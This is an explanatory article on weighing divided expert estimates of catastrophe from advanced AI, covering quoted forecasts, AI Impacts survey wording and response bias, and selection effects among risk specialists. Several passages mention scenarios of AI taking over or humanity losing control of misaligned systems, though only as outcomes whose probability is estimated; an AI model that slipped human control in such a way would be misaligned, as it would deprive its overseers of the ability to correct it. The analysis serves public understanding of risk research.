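# Will advanced AI turn out extremely badly? How to weigh your own view against divided experts

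## The question, the people asked and the terms used

People who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree widely about whether its most advanced forms will end in catastrophe for humanity. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, puts the chance at 99.99%. Yann LeCun, one of the best-known researchers in the field, thinks it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Scribner (2026) reported both views in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, which explains "p(doom)", shorthand for a person's best guess at the probability of such a catastrophe. For years the term was used mainly by AI researchers and on a few internet forums. In September 2026 a much larger public began to argue about it.

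On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, having spent three years training models there and at OpenAI, another leading AI company. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence (AI smarter than the most capable humans) and of "gambling with our lives". CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports his post and the public reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what its makers intend. Hubinger agreed with Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. He rated the risk from the models then on the market as low. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* notes that this was his own view and not the company's.

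The next day a BBC presenter asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning, about Hubinger's figure. According to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026), he answered that nobody knows how to estimate such a thing, but that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". On 3 October, Geoffrey Irving, who had been chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, gave about a 50% chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). He didn't mean the figure to be precise, but used it to express that several of the most basic disputes about AI remain open.

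A week after Coxon's resignation, Scripps News reported objections from other scientists, who rejected the whole line of thought. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, complained that nobody could prove such claims wrong. She also noted that nuclear facilities are not connected to the public internet. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, responded to the fear of an engineered plague by comparing making a virus to building with Lego without the instructions. The sequence, the temperature and the order of steps all have to be right, or the thing collapses. Blueprints for chemical weapons are already on the internet, yet such weapons are rare, which he credits to laws, policing and control of supplies. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence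 Research Institute and a leading voice on the alarmed side, thinks such details miss the point because an AI that had learned to improve itself would find methods no human has imagined, an argument Xing calls handwaving.

Some people hold views in between. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry's claims, thought Coxon exaggerated what AI is likely to do soon but found his description of the thinking inside the two companies plausible (Talking Points Memo, *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*).

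Hinton, Irving, Khlaaf and Xing each know far more about AI than nearly anyone who reads their words, but they cannot all be right. A reader who is already alarmed can side with Irving, but then has to suppose that Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, has misjudged how hard it is to make a plague. If an unworried reader sides with Xing, they have to suppose that Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Irving, the former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, are afraid for no good reason. Deferring to the experts doesn't help much either, because the reader still has to decide which experts to trust.

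### Several questions under one name

Experts may disagree less than they seem to, because they are often estimating different things. For example, The Conversation reports Hinton's 10 to 20% as the chance that AI leads to human extinction within three decades. In an interview that Fortune quotes, he gives the same 10 to 20% as the chance that AI systems "take over", with no deadline and no mention of anyone dying.

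"Extremely badly" could refer to several outcomes. Extinction means that no human is left alive. Mass death means that most people die but some survive and might rebuild. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity loses for good the ability to decide its own future, though people may live on, perhaps even comfortably. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, distinguishes these outcomes more carefully than most. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, quotes two of his estimates from 2023, both for the ten years after powerful AI is built. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die and a 46% chance that humanity has "irreversibly messed up our future". At least 26 of those 46 percentage points must therefore cover futures that are ruined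 but in which most people are still alive after ten years. A journalist could report either number, accurately enough, as Christiano's p(doom).

Looser wording is common. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists his estimate alongside other people's estimates for extinction. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reported that Samuel Marks, a colleague of Hubinger's, spoke of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", where the words in brackets could cover a wide range of outcomes.

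The largest surveys of AI researchers, run by an organisation called AI Impacts, use fixed wordings. In one question, respondents give a probability to each of five possible long-run effects of advanced AI, from extremely good to extremely bad. An *extremely bad outcome* is the worst of the five, with human extinction as its example. A separate question covers *extinction or severe disempowerment*, which includes a permanent loss of human power as well as extinction. A consistent person's probability for this broader category can't be lower than their probability for extinction alone.

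Estimates also cover different periods. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. In the summary of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, his claim became one about "this decade", which cuts the period to three or four years. Other people answer for the years up to 2100, or for all time. No exact rule converts a ten-year figure into one for a century, but simple arithmetic shows how much the period can matter. If the risk were 10% in every decade, the chance of getting through three decades would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, so the risk over thirty years would be 27%. By 2100 it would be 54%. But the danger probably isn't constant. Someone who thinks the danger is greatest when AI first overtakes humans, and that humanity is fairly safe afterwards, could consistently say 10% for the decade and 11% for the century.

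Many estimates also rest on a condition. The AI Impacts surveys ask about *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), their term for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. One can ask how likely an extremely bad outcome is if somebody builds HLMI, or how likely it is overall, given that perhaps nobody will. The two are linked as follows, where the upright bar means "given":

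P(bad) = P(HLMI) × P(bad | HLMI) + P(no HLMI) × P(bad | no HLMI)

A person might give a 60% chance to HLMI by 2100, and a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome if it arrives by then. The risk from that route is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, or 6%. AI could also do terrible harm without HLMI, for example if a terrorist used a lesser system to make a pathogen. If the person gives that a 1% chance in the case where HLMI doesn't arrive by 2100, it adds 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004, or 0.4 of a percentage point, for a total of 6.4%.

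So two people can give estimates of 10% and 6% and agree about everything. People can also give the same estimate and disagree. Someone who thinks HLMI by 2100 is only 20% likely, but puts the overall risk from it at 10%, must believe that HLMI would end extremely badly half the time, which is a much darker view of the technology than the 10% suggests.

The last ambiguity is what a forecast assumes governments and companies will do. Mattila reports in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that David Krueger, a former Cambridge professor who helped to set up the UK institute where Irving later worked, believes human extinction is "more likely than not" if governments do not change course. Similarly, Christiano said in September 2026 that he expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence for good if companies build it "without more robust alignment". An unconditional forecast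 also has to include a guess about how people will react to the danger.

In an invented example, Anna thinks that extinction is 60% likely if governments do nothing and 10% likely if they act, and she gives even odds to their acting. Her overall figure is therefore 35%. Ben also says 35%, but he thinks that nothing governments do will make any difference, so only Anna has good reason to campaign for new laws. The book's website objects to single p(doom) figures for this reason and calls for a separate probability for each way society could respond. It adds that high figures could help to bring about the disaster if everyone mistook estimates like Anna's for estimates like Ben's. That seems a fair point against quoting the figures on their own, but it is no reason to stop collecting them.

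### The three groups

Three groups have answered versions of these questions in surveys. *AI researchers* publish technical work on AI, whether or not they have studied its long-run effects; Xing and Hinton are examples. *AI risk specialists* work on the long-run or catastrophic effects of AI. *Superforecasters* are generalists, often with no background in AI, who have a tested record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions, such as whether a government will fall within the year.

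The groups overlap. Hubinger and Irving do technical research on alignment, so they count as both researchers and risk specialists. Many relevant people belong to none of the groups, such as Herbert Lin, a Stanford scholar who sits on the Science and Security Board of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He told Scripps News that "precious few AI people" know anything about nuclear weapons. His complaint applies equally to knowledge of virology, and it applies to superforecasters as much as to anyone.

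### Credences, odds and averages

A *credence* is the probability that a person gives to a claim. It need not rest on a count of past cases, and for human extinction there are none. Hinton said on CNN in August 2026 that anyone who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". Scribner quotes the remark beside Hinton's own estimate of 10 to 20%.

Credences near zero are hard to compare as percentages. On a chart from 0 to 100%, the points for 0.1% and 1% nearly touch, although one is ten times the other. Converting credences to odds and then to log odds makes such differences easier to see. The *odds* of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, p / (1 − p), so 10% becomes 1 to 9. *Log odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above.

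| Credence | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.9 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.6 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.2 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.2 |
| 99.99% | 9,999 to 1 | 9.2 |

The log odds scale is useful because evidence multiplies odds. Suppose a person learns something that is ten times as likely to turn up if a claim is true as if it is false. Their odds should grow tenfold, which adds 2.3 to the log odds, wherever they began. Someone who started at 50% should move to about 91%, and someone who started at 0.1% should move to about 1%. The second change is barely visible on a percentage chart, but the two are the same size in log odds. Moving a person from 0.1% to 10% therefore takes about as much evidence as moving a person from 10% to 92%.

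Surveyors usually summarize a group's answers with a mean or a median. The *mean* is the sum of the answers divided by their number, and the *median* is the middle answer when they are put in order. Suppose five people answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 90%. Their median is 5% and their mean is about 21%. If the highest answer drops from 90% to 30%, the mean falls to about 9% and the median stays at 5%. If the lowest answer drops from 0.1% to one in a million, the median stays the same and the mean barely changes, even though the drop is huge on the log odds scale. When answers are this lopsided, which average is used can matter more than who is asked.

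### What one thinks oneself, and what one thinks after listening

An *independent impression* is what a person believes from the arguments and evidence, without counting other people's opinions. An *all-things-considered view* is what they believe after counting those opinions as evidence too.

A hiker looks at the morning sky and thinks rain is 20% likely. The forecast gives a 70% chance, and the owner of the hut where she slept agrees. She knows that both are usually better at this than she is, so she settles on 60% and packs a coat. Her independent impression is still 20%, because the clouds look the same to her. She should use 60% to decide about the coat, but if another walker who has read the same forecast asks what she makes of the sky, 20% is the helpful answer. If she says 60%, the walker will take it for a second opinion supporting the forecast, even though most of it comes from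 the forecast.

When AI experts are asked for their number, they rarely specify whether it is their own estimate or one adjusted for what other people think. Hinton did so in a public question-and-answer session in 2024. He said that he himself put the existential threat at more than 50%, a remark that If Anyone Builds It quotes. He explained that he does not usually give that figure because other people think the risk is smaller, and that allowing for the opinions of everyone he knows brings him to something like 10 to 20%. The figure that newspapers repeat as Hinton's is therefore partly based on what his colleagues believe. In September 2026, a BBC presenter put Hubinger's 10% to Hinton, who agreed that it was not unreasonable. A reader who treats the two men's figures as separate estimates may therefore be counting some of the same opinion twice.

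## Reading the surveys of AI researchers

In the month that Coxon resigned, AI Impacts published the fourth round of its survey of AI researchers. The median respondent put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 10%, up from 5% in the previous round, and the mean answer was 18.3%. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at one of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). About 10%, or 2,052 people, replied. AI Impacts then removed those it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580, the number in the title of its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The researchers answered in December 2024, so the results don't reflect anything AI systems have done since.

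Over the years AI Impacts has asked about catastrophe in four ways, and the results only make sense if one keeps them apart.

- In the *value question*, respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among the five long-run effects, the worst of which reads "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".
- In the *general question*, they give the probability that future AI advances will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".
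- The *control question* is about the same outcome, but only where it results from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
- The *hundred-year question* is the general question with the words "within the next 100 years" added.

In 2023 every respondent got the value question, and AI Impacts picked one of the other three for each person at random.

| Round | Invited | Replied | Question (answers) | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
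|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two conferences in 2015 | 352 (about a fifth) | Value | 5% | – | – |
| 2022 | A random half of authors at the same two in 2021 | 738 (17%) | Value (559) | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| | | | General (149) | 5% | – | – |
| | | | Control (162) | 10% | – | – |
| 2023 | Authors at six venues in 2022 | 2,778 (15%) | Value (2,704) | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| | | | General (1,321) | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
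| | | | Control (661) | 10% | – | 51% |
| | | | Hundred-year (655) | 5% | – | 41% |
| 2024 | Authors at the same six in 2023 | 2,052 (10%) | General | 10% | 18.3% | – |
| | | | General, control and hundred-year together (1,489) | 10% | 18.2% | 51% |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, gives the figures for those years except the mean of 16.2%, which is from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). For 2016, the number of replies is from AI Impacts and the other figures are from Vox's *Thousands of AI experts are torn about what they've created*. For 2024, the pooled median is from SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* and the other figures are from Portfolio. A dash marks a number that none of these sources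 gives.

Medians are easy to misread. With a median of 5%, as in the 2016 survey, a researcher who answered 6% is in the upper half and one who answered 4% is in the lower half. Vox wrongly explained that median as meaning that half the researchers thought extinction "overwhelmingly likely" and the other half thought the chance negligible.

### How much changed after 2023

The median doubled from 5% to 10% in fourteen months, but the shift in opinion was probably small. In 2023, 47% of those who got the general question answered 10% or more. Once that share reaches half, the median is at least 10%. People like round numbers, so presumably few of them answered 6, 7, 8 or 9%. If so, the median would double if just a few respondents in every hundred moved from 5% to 10%. The other figures also suggest a small shift. The mean for the general question rose by about two points, from 16.2% to 18.3%.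 Across the three extinction questions of 2023 combined, about 46.5% of people gave 10% or more, compared with 51% in the latest round.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers came to expect HLMI sooner but gave less weight to its ending extremely badly. OpenAI launched ChatGPT between the two rounds, and the date by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047. Over the same period, the mean answer to the value question fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. AI Impacts also invited researchers from six venues in 2023, up from two, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the original two held much the same opinions as the full sample.

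### What the wording does

In 2023 the value question and the general question had the same median, 5%, but their means were 9% and 16.2%. On either question, nobody in the lower half of the answers gave more than 5%, so that half can add at most 2.5 points to the mean. The more worried half must therefore have averaged between 13% and 18% on the value question, and between 27% and 32% on the general question. The general question's wording did not visibly change the median, but it roughly doubled the average answer of the more worried half.

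Logically, the general question should have produced the lower estimates, because it doesn't ask respondents to assume that HLMI will exist. Suppose everyone thought HLMI was 80% likely and gave a 9% chance of catastrophe if it arrives. The risk from HLMI would then be 0.8 × 0.09 = 7.2%. For the total risk to reach 16.2%, the other 9 percentage points would have to come from the 20% of futures in which nobody builds HLMI, and AI would have to cause extinction or severe disempowerment in 45% of those. It would be odd to think that weaker AI is five times as dangerous as HLMI.

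A likelier explanation is that people who split 100% between five outcomes are reminded of the good ones, while people who get the general question read only about the catastrophe. The two questions also cover slightly different things. Someone who expects machines to take charge permanently but treat people well might call that severe disempowerment without calling it extremely bad. The published figures don't show how much each explanation contributes.

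The question about loss of control got higher answers than the general question. The median was 10% instead of 5%, and 51% of people gave at least 10%, against 47%. This is strange because loss of control is only one way AI could ruin humanity, so the answers should have been no higher. A government or a terrorist could also use AI to do so on purpose. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, and with groups of this size the four-point gap could be chance, as its standard error is about 2.4 points. Still, naming a cause may have raised the answers by making a disaster easier to picture.

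Respondents were much less consistent about dates. They gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, but didn't give machines the same chance of being able to take over every occupation until 2116, although an occupation is roughly a set of tasks. In the latest round, according to Portfolio, the dates were 2042 and 2098. The question format also mattered. The 50% point for HLMI was 17 years away when Grace and colleagues named the probabilities and asked for years, but 34 years away when they named the years and asked for probabilities.

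In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi also objects that the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans in all professions two years after high-level machine intelligence arrives. He argues that machines that do everything better than people, and are built in a completely different way, would be vastly better from the first day. He seems right that these answers don't fit together well. Grace and colleagues themselves treat such inconsistencies as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts.

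Differences such as medians of 5% and 10%, or means of 16% and 18%, are therefore too small to change anyone's mind. One survey got 9% and 16.2% for nearly the same outcome, which gives a rough idea of how much wording alone can change the answers.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the project, also says she can't tell how respondents divided these probabilities between literal extinction and other outcomes about as bad. She has some evidence that the share for extinction is low, because several people wrote in about other dangers and AI researchers tend to talk more about those. Headlines that report the latest median as a 10% risk of extinction therefore go beyond what respondents said.

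### Hope and fear in the same people

Many of the researchers surveyed are both hopeful and worried. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought that good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, while 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Overall, 64% gave some probability to both extremes.

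About 33% of all respondents (48% of the 68% who were optimists) were optimists who saw at least a 1-in-20 chance of an extremely bad outcome. Since 58% of all respondents saw at least that much risk, more than half of the people who saw it expected AI to turn out well. A newspaper could truthfully report either that two thirds of AI researchers think good outcomes are more likely than bad ones, or that most AI researchers see at least a 1-in-20 chance of something like extinction.

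Respondents' other answers are just as mixed. Just over half told AI Impacts that people's concerns about AI were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. Yet 70% wanted society to give more priority to safety research. In the latest round, Portfolio reports, 34% of respondents said faster AI progress over the next five years would make them most hopeful about humanity's future, and another 34% said slower progress would.

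Much of the 5% figure comes from people who expect AI to do more good than harm, so an unworried reader can't dismiss it as the answer of a few pessimists. But many of the people who gave 5% or 10% did not think that risk made developing AI a bad bet overall, which is a difficulty for an alarmed reader.

### The people who did not reply

Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts emailed in December 2024 did not reply. Perhaps people who fear AI were more likely to reply than people who think such fears are silly.

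AI Impacts replies that low response rates are normal. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, and the expected rate for surveys sent to over 20,000 people was about 10%. O'Donovan and colleagues later recruited AI researchers for a survey in a similar way and got a 4% response rate. Even if that's all true, it doesn't answer the objection, because a survey with a normal response rate can still have a large bias.

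Simple arithmetic shows how large the bias could be. Let *r* be the share of invited researchers who replied, *s* the share of those who gave 10% or more, and *x* the share of the silent ones who would have done so. The share among everyone invited is then

P = r × s + (1 − r) × x

With *r* at 10% and *s* at 51%, this comes to 5.1% plus nine tenths of *x*. The true share is therefore 5.1% if none of the researchers who didn't respond would have given 10% or more, and 95.1% if all of them would have. So on the response rate alone, the survey is compatible with almost any true share.

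Neither extreme is believable, and the cases in between are easier to describe with odds. Among those who replied, 51% put the chance at 10% or more, which is odds of 51 to 49. If researchers who hold that view were twice as likely to reply as the rest, the odds among everyone invited would be half as large, meaning that 34% of them hold it.

| How likely researchers at 10% or more were to reply, compared with the rest | Their share of everyone invited |
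|---|---|
| Half as likely | 68% |
| Equally likely | 51% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 41% |
| Twice as likely | 34% |
| Three times as likely | 26% |
| Ten times as likely | 9% |

Most of the evidence on which row is right comes from the 2023 round. AI Impacts' invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so most people who ignored the email didn't know the survey would ask about extinction. AI Impacts also offered $50 or a donation to charity, after a pilot in which paid invitations got a substantially higher response than unpaid ones. Payment helps here because it attracts people who don't care about the topic.

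Some people looked at the questions before deciding whether to take part. Of the 3,270 who opened the survey, 492 left without answering anything. If all of them would have put the risk below 10%, the share putting it at 10% or more on the general question would fall from 47% to about 40%. If none of them would have, it would rise to 55%. The true effect is probably smaller, since they could see only the first three pages, and human extinction came up only on the third. About 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, and at least 90% of those who saw any given ordinary question answered it. AI Impacts calculated that even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the question had been among the least worried, the median would still have been 5%.

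AI safety researchers are probably keener than others to take part, as AI Impacts concedes, but there are too few of them to explain the result. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them gave 10% or more on the general question, about 41% of the remaining respondents would still have done so.

Some groups replied less often than others. Women responded at about two thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only around a tenth of those invited. People who took their first degree in Asia also responded less and gave higher risk figures, so their absence lowers the survey's risk estimates rather than raising them. If fear of AI affected replies about as strongly as gender did, the true share would be near the table's 41%.

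In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined its survey a link to explain why. Only twelve people out of many thousands did, and two of them mentioned the harm they thought such research would do, for example by drawing attention away from present problems. These responses are too few to show how common such refusals are, but they show that some critics of the survey do stay away from it.

I think this evidence best fits a true share between about a third and a little over half, and it would be overconfident to give a single number.

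Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks the sample probably also underrepresents staff at frontier AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from such companies and from universities. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, and the academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the company researchers. Adding more company staff to the survey might therefore raise its figures, although 25 interviews can't show by how much. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may contain too many people with high hopes for what the field can achieve. Those hopes could make them expect powerful AI sooner without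 making them more afraid of it.

### Leading questions, little thought and round numbers

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich has objected that the questions presuppose danger. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* similarly argues that framing the questions this way promotes the idea of a threat. Critics can also point to the surveys' organizers and funders. Vox notes that the people who ran the 2016 survey were concerned about extinction from AI. The later rounds received money from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both fund work on AI risk.

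AI Impacts answers that funding for this work was easy to find, so it had little reason to please anyone. It says that, to reduce bias, it spent much of the money on paying respondents. It tested its questions on researchers who talked through their answers. In 2023, half of the respondents answered questions on everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction.

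This deals with the order of the questions, but a question can still sway people by describing only a disaster. The value question is the better test because it lists good outcomes beside bad ones, and its mean was 9% rather than 16.2%. Dietterich's objection therefore has some force against the mean but little against the median, which stayed at 5%.

Critics also say that respondents had hardly thought about the matter, which is true of many of them. AI Impacts replies that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else, 5%. Those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about them gave similar or somewhat higher figures.

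That is good evidence that people with a special interest in AI risk did not produce the 5%, but weaker evidence that 5% is right. If someone can't remember ever thinking about a question, their answer probably contains little information, and it is a bit suspicious that people who have thought hard and people who haven't give the same number. The higher figures from people who have thought more don't show that thinking raises the estimate, because people who are already afraid have more reason to think about the question.

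The last criticism is that people who rarely deal with very small probabilities may write 5% when they only mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". A better way of asking might get 0.01% or far less. In one experiment, Karger and colleagues (2023) asked college graduates to estimate existential risk from AI. Some of them first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Grace and colleagues report that the two groups' answers differed by a factor of almost a million.

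That is like dividing 5% by a million, which gives 1 in 20 million. An equally large move upward in log odds would turn 5% into about 99.998%. If the format can affect AI researchers' answers this much too, their figures are very weak evidence of what they believe.

AI Impacts doubts that the question format can explain the higher estimates. Someone whose real guess is one in a million, and who feels they should enter a whole number, would naturally write 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see why they would write 5%. Many respondents also gave 10%, 50% or more, and these can't all be failed attempts to express a tiny number. As far as AI Impacts knew, nobody else had repeated the experiment, and even if others did, they would still need to show that the format that mentions lightning gives more accurate answers. AI Impacts also argues that if examples of rare events led people to give tiny estimates,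 the people who had thought longest about AI risk should have come across such examples and lowered their estimates, but they haven't.

These replies are fairly strong for AI researchers, who routinely work with probabilities, but weaker for respondents who answered near the bottom of the scale. AI Impacts accepts that many answers of 0% and 1% might stand for small fractions of a percent. That hardly affects the averages, but the results don't show whether such a respondent thinks the risk is 1 in 200 or 1 in a million. Randomly giving each AI researcher one of the two formats would be an easy way to find out more.

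Formats can push answers up as well. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on an audience at Harvard University who answered an adapted version of the general question by choosing between ranges, such as 40 to 60%. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%. However, they had chosen to attend an event on the subject, they answered more than two years after the 2023 researchers, and their question included the extra word "unimpeded" in brackets, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to the ranges.

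### Other surveys of researchers

Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, asking when HLMI would come and what risks it would bring (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). The respondents expected superintelligence less than thirty years after HLMI. Few of them can have imagined the systems people now use every day, so their answers are mainly of historical interest.

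The survey that Zhang and colleagues ran in 2019 is a closer comparison. They wrote to 2,652 researchers who had published in 2018 at the two conferences that AI Impacts used in 2016 and 2022, and 524 took part. According to Grace and colleagues, the median probability was 2% for an "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" outcome and 20% for an extremely good one. AI Impacts got a median of 5% for the extremely bad outcome in both 2016 and 2022. The difference between 2% and 5% is less than one unit in log odds, so the surveys don't disagree by much. But Zhang's result shows that the median in a survey of researchers can be lower than 5%.

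Other surveys offered categories instead of probabilities. In 2022, 36% of 327 researchers in computational linguistics agreed it was plausible that decisions by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The 327 respondents were about 5% of the people the survey was meant to cover. One can't turn their answers into a probability, because two people who both think the risk is 2% may disagree about whether to call it plausible. Svenska Dagbladet, a Swedish newspaper, asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk by 2050 of extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control over the future. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University put the risk at 60 to 80%, while others called it low and a further group thought too little was known to estimate it.

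The most recent poll is also among the weakest. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that Cybernews, an online publication, questioned 103 researchers in October 2026, and that 9.7% of them, or ten people, expected AI to have an extremely negative effect on humanity in the long run. The only stated requirement for taking part was having written or contributed to work on AI, which could be a paper no journal had reviewed. The 9.7% is the share of people who picked one answer from a list, so it can't be compared with AI Impacts' median of 10%.

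People who think the worry is overblown can cite a much larger survey. Portfolio describes a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. This appears to be the study by O'Donovan and colleagues, which had a 4% response rate. Its result seems to contradict the latest AI Impacts survey, in which most respondents gave such a risk at least a 10% chance.

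The two results are compatible because the questions differ. In AI Impacts' own latest survey, 83% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 43% thought the same of a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals. Each person can have only one main concern, and most will choose something they can already see happening. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance and is nearly certain that deepfakes will spread can name deepfakes as their main concern and still take extinction seriously.

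## Reading the estimates of AI risk specialists and forecasters

AI risk specialists give higher figures than AI researchers. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related work, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 people who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%. Nobody answered below 5%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

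The specialists' 25% is two and a half times the 10% that the median AI researcher gave for a similar outcome in December 2024, but the two questions differed. The Summit's question stopped at 2100 and didn't mention AI, while the researchers' question had no end date. AI probably accounts for most of the 25%, given who was answering, but one attendee wrote that most of their probability came from the knock-on effects of new technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

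Attendees also understood "disempowerment" in different ways. One put the chance of extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but said such a future might not be bad. Another wouldn't describe a future without humans like today's as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. So some of the 25% may cover futures that the people who gave it wouldn't call extremely bad.

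### How the guest list affects the figure

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit and invites the guests. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and many of its members think AI is one of the greatest threats to humanity. People also rarely spend their careers on a threat they consider negligible. The organisers say their sample probably leans towards people who already take the danger seriously.

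An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 1,000 people understand AI equally well. Of these, 800 put the risk at 1%, 150 put it at 10% and 50 put it at 40%, so the median is 1% and the mean is 4.3%. Suppose also that each person's chance of going to work on AI risk equals their own estimate of the risk. Then 8 of the people at 1% will do so, along with 15 of those at 10% and 20 of those at 40%. Among these 43 specialists the median is 10% and the mean is 22%, although nobody has learned anything or changed their mind. In general, if the chance of joining the field is proportional to a person's estimate *p*, then

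mean among specialists = (mean of p² among everyone) ÷ (mean of p among everyone)

The more widely people's estimates vary, the further the specialists' mean rises above everyone else's.

This doesn't show that the specialists are wrong. If the true risk were 40%, the people who noticed it first would also be the ones who went to work on it. But a reader can't tell from the 25% alone how much of it comes from knowledge and how much from selection. The median from a meeting of people sceptical of such risks would be just as hard to interpret. One such sceptic, the philosopher David Thorstad, gave 0.00002% for the years up to 2070 when pressed for a number in 2021.

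The guest list was also selective within the field. One researcher complained that the Summit draws on a single circle, which he guessed does about 30% of the thinking on AI safety and existential risk. Another listed circles outside it, including campaigners for a pause in AI development, people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and academics in machine learning. An attendee replied that about half of the circles on that list were decently represented. Campaigners for a pause and people around MIRI are probably more alarmed than the typical guest, and academics are probably less so, so it is hard to say whether a fuller guest list would have raised or lowered the median.

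### An earlier survey of the same field

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people who worked at OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI or three other organisations, or who had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four people (about 38%) replied.

In both questions, he asked how likely it was that the future would turn out far less valuable than it could have been. For this happening because humanity had not done enough technical safety research, the median estimate was 20% and the mean about 30%. For it happening because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended, the median was 30% and the mean about 40%.

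Neither question had an end date or required anyone to die. A future in which everyone lives comfortably but humanity achieves only a small part of its potential might count. One respondent pointed this out and said they would have given a lower probability if only terrible futures counted.

Around the same time, another team surveyed much the same field about the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI. The 75 people who responded gave a median of 10% and a mean of 23%. These answers were lower than those in Bensinger's survey, even though the team's definition included deliberate misuse of AI, which should have raised them. The difference may be partly due to who replied. Five of the 27 people who told Bensinger where they worked were at MIRI, compared with one of 43 in the other survey. MIRI's staff gave a mean of 80% on his question about unintended behaviour, while OpenAI's staff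 gave a mean of about 21%. The other team also had people choose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem normal.

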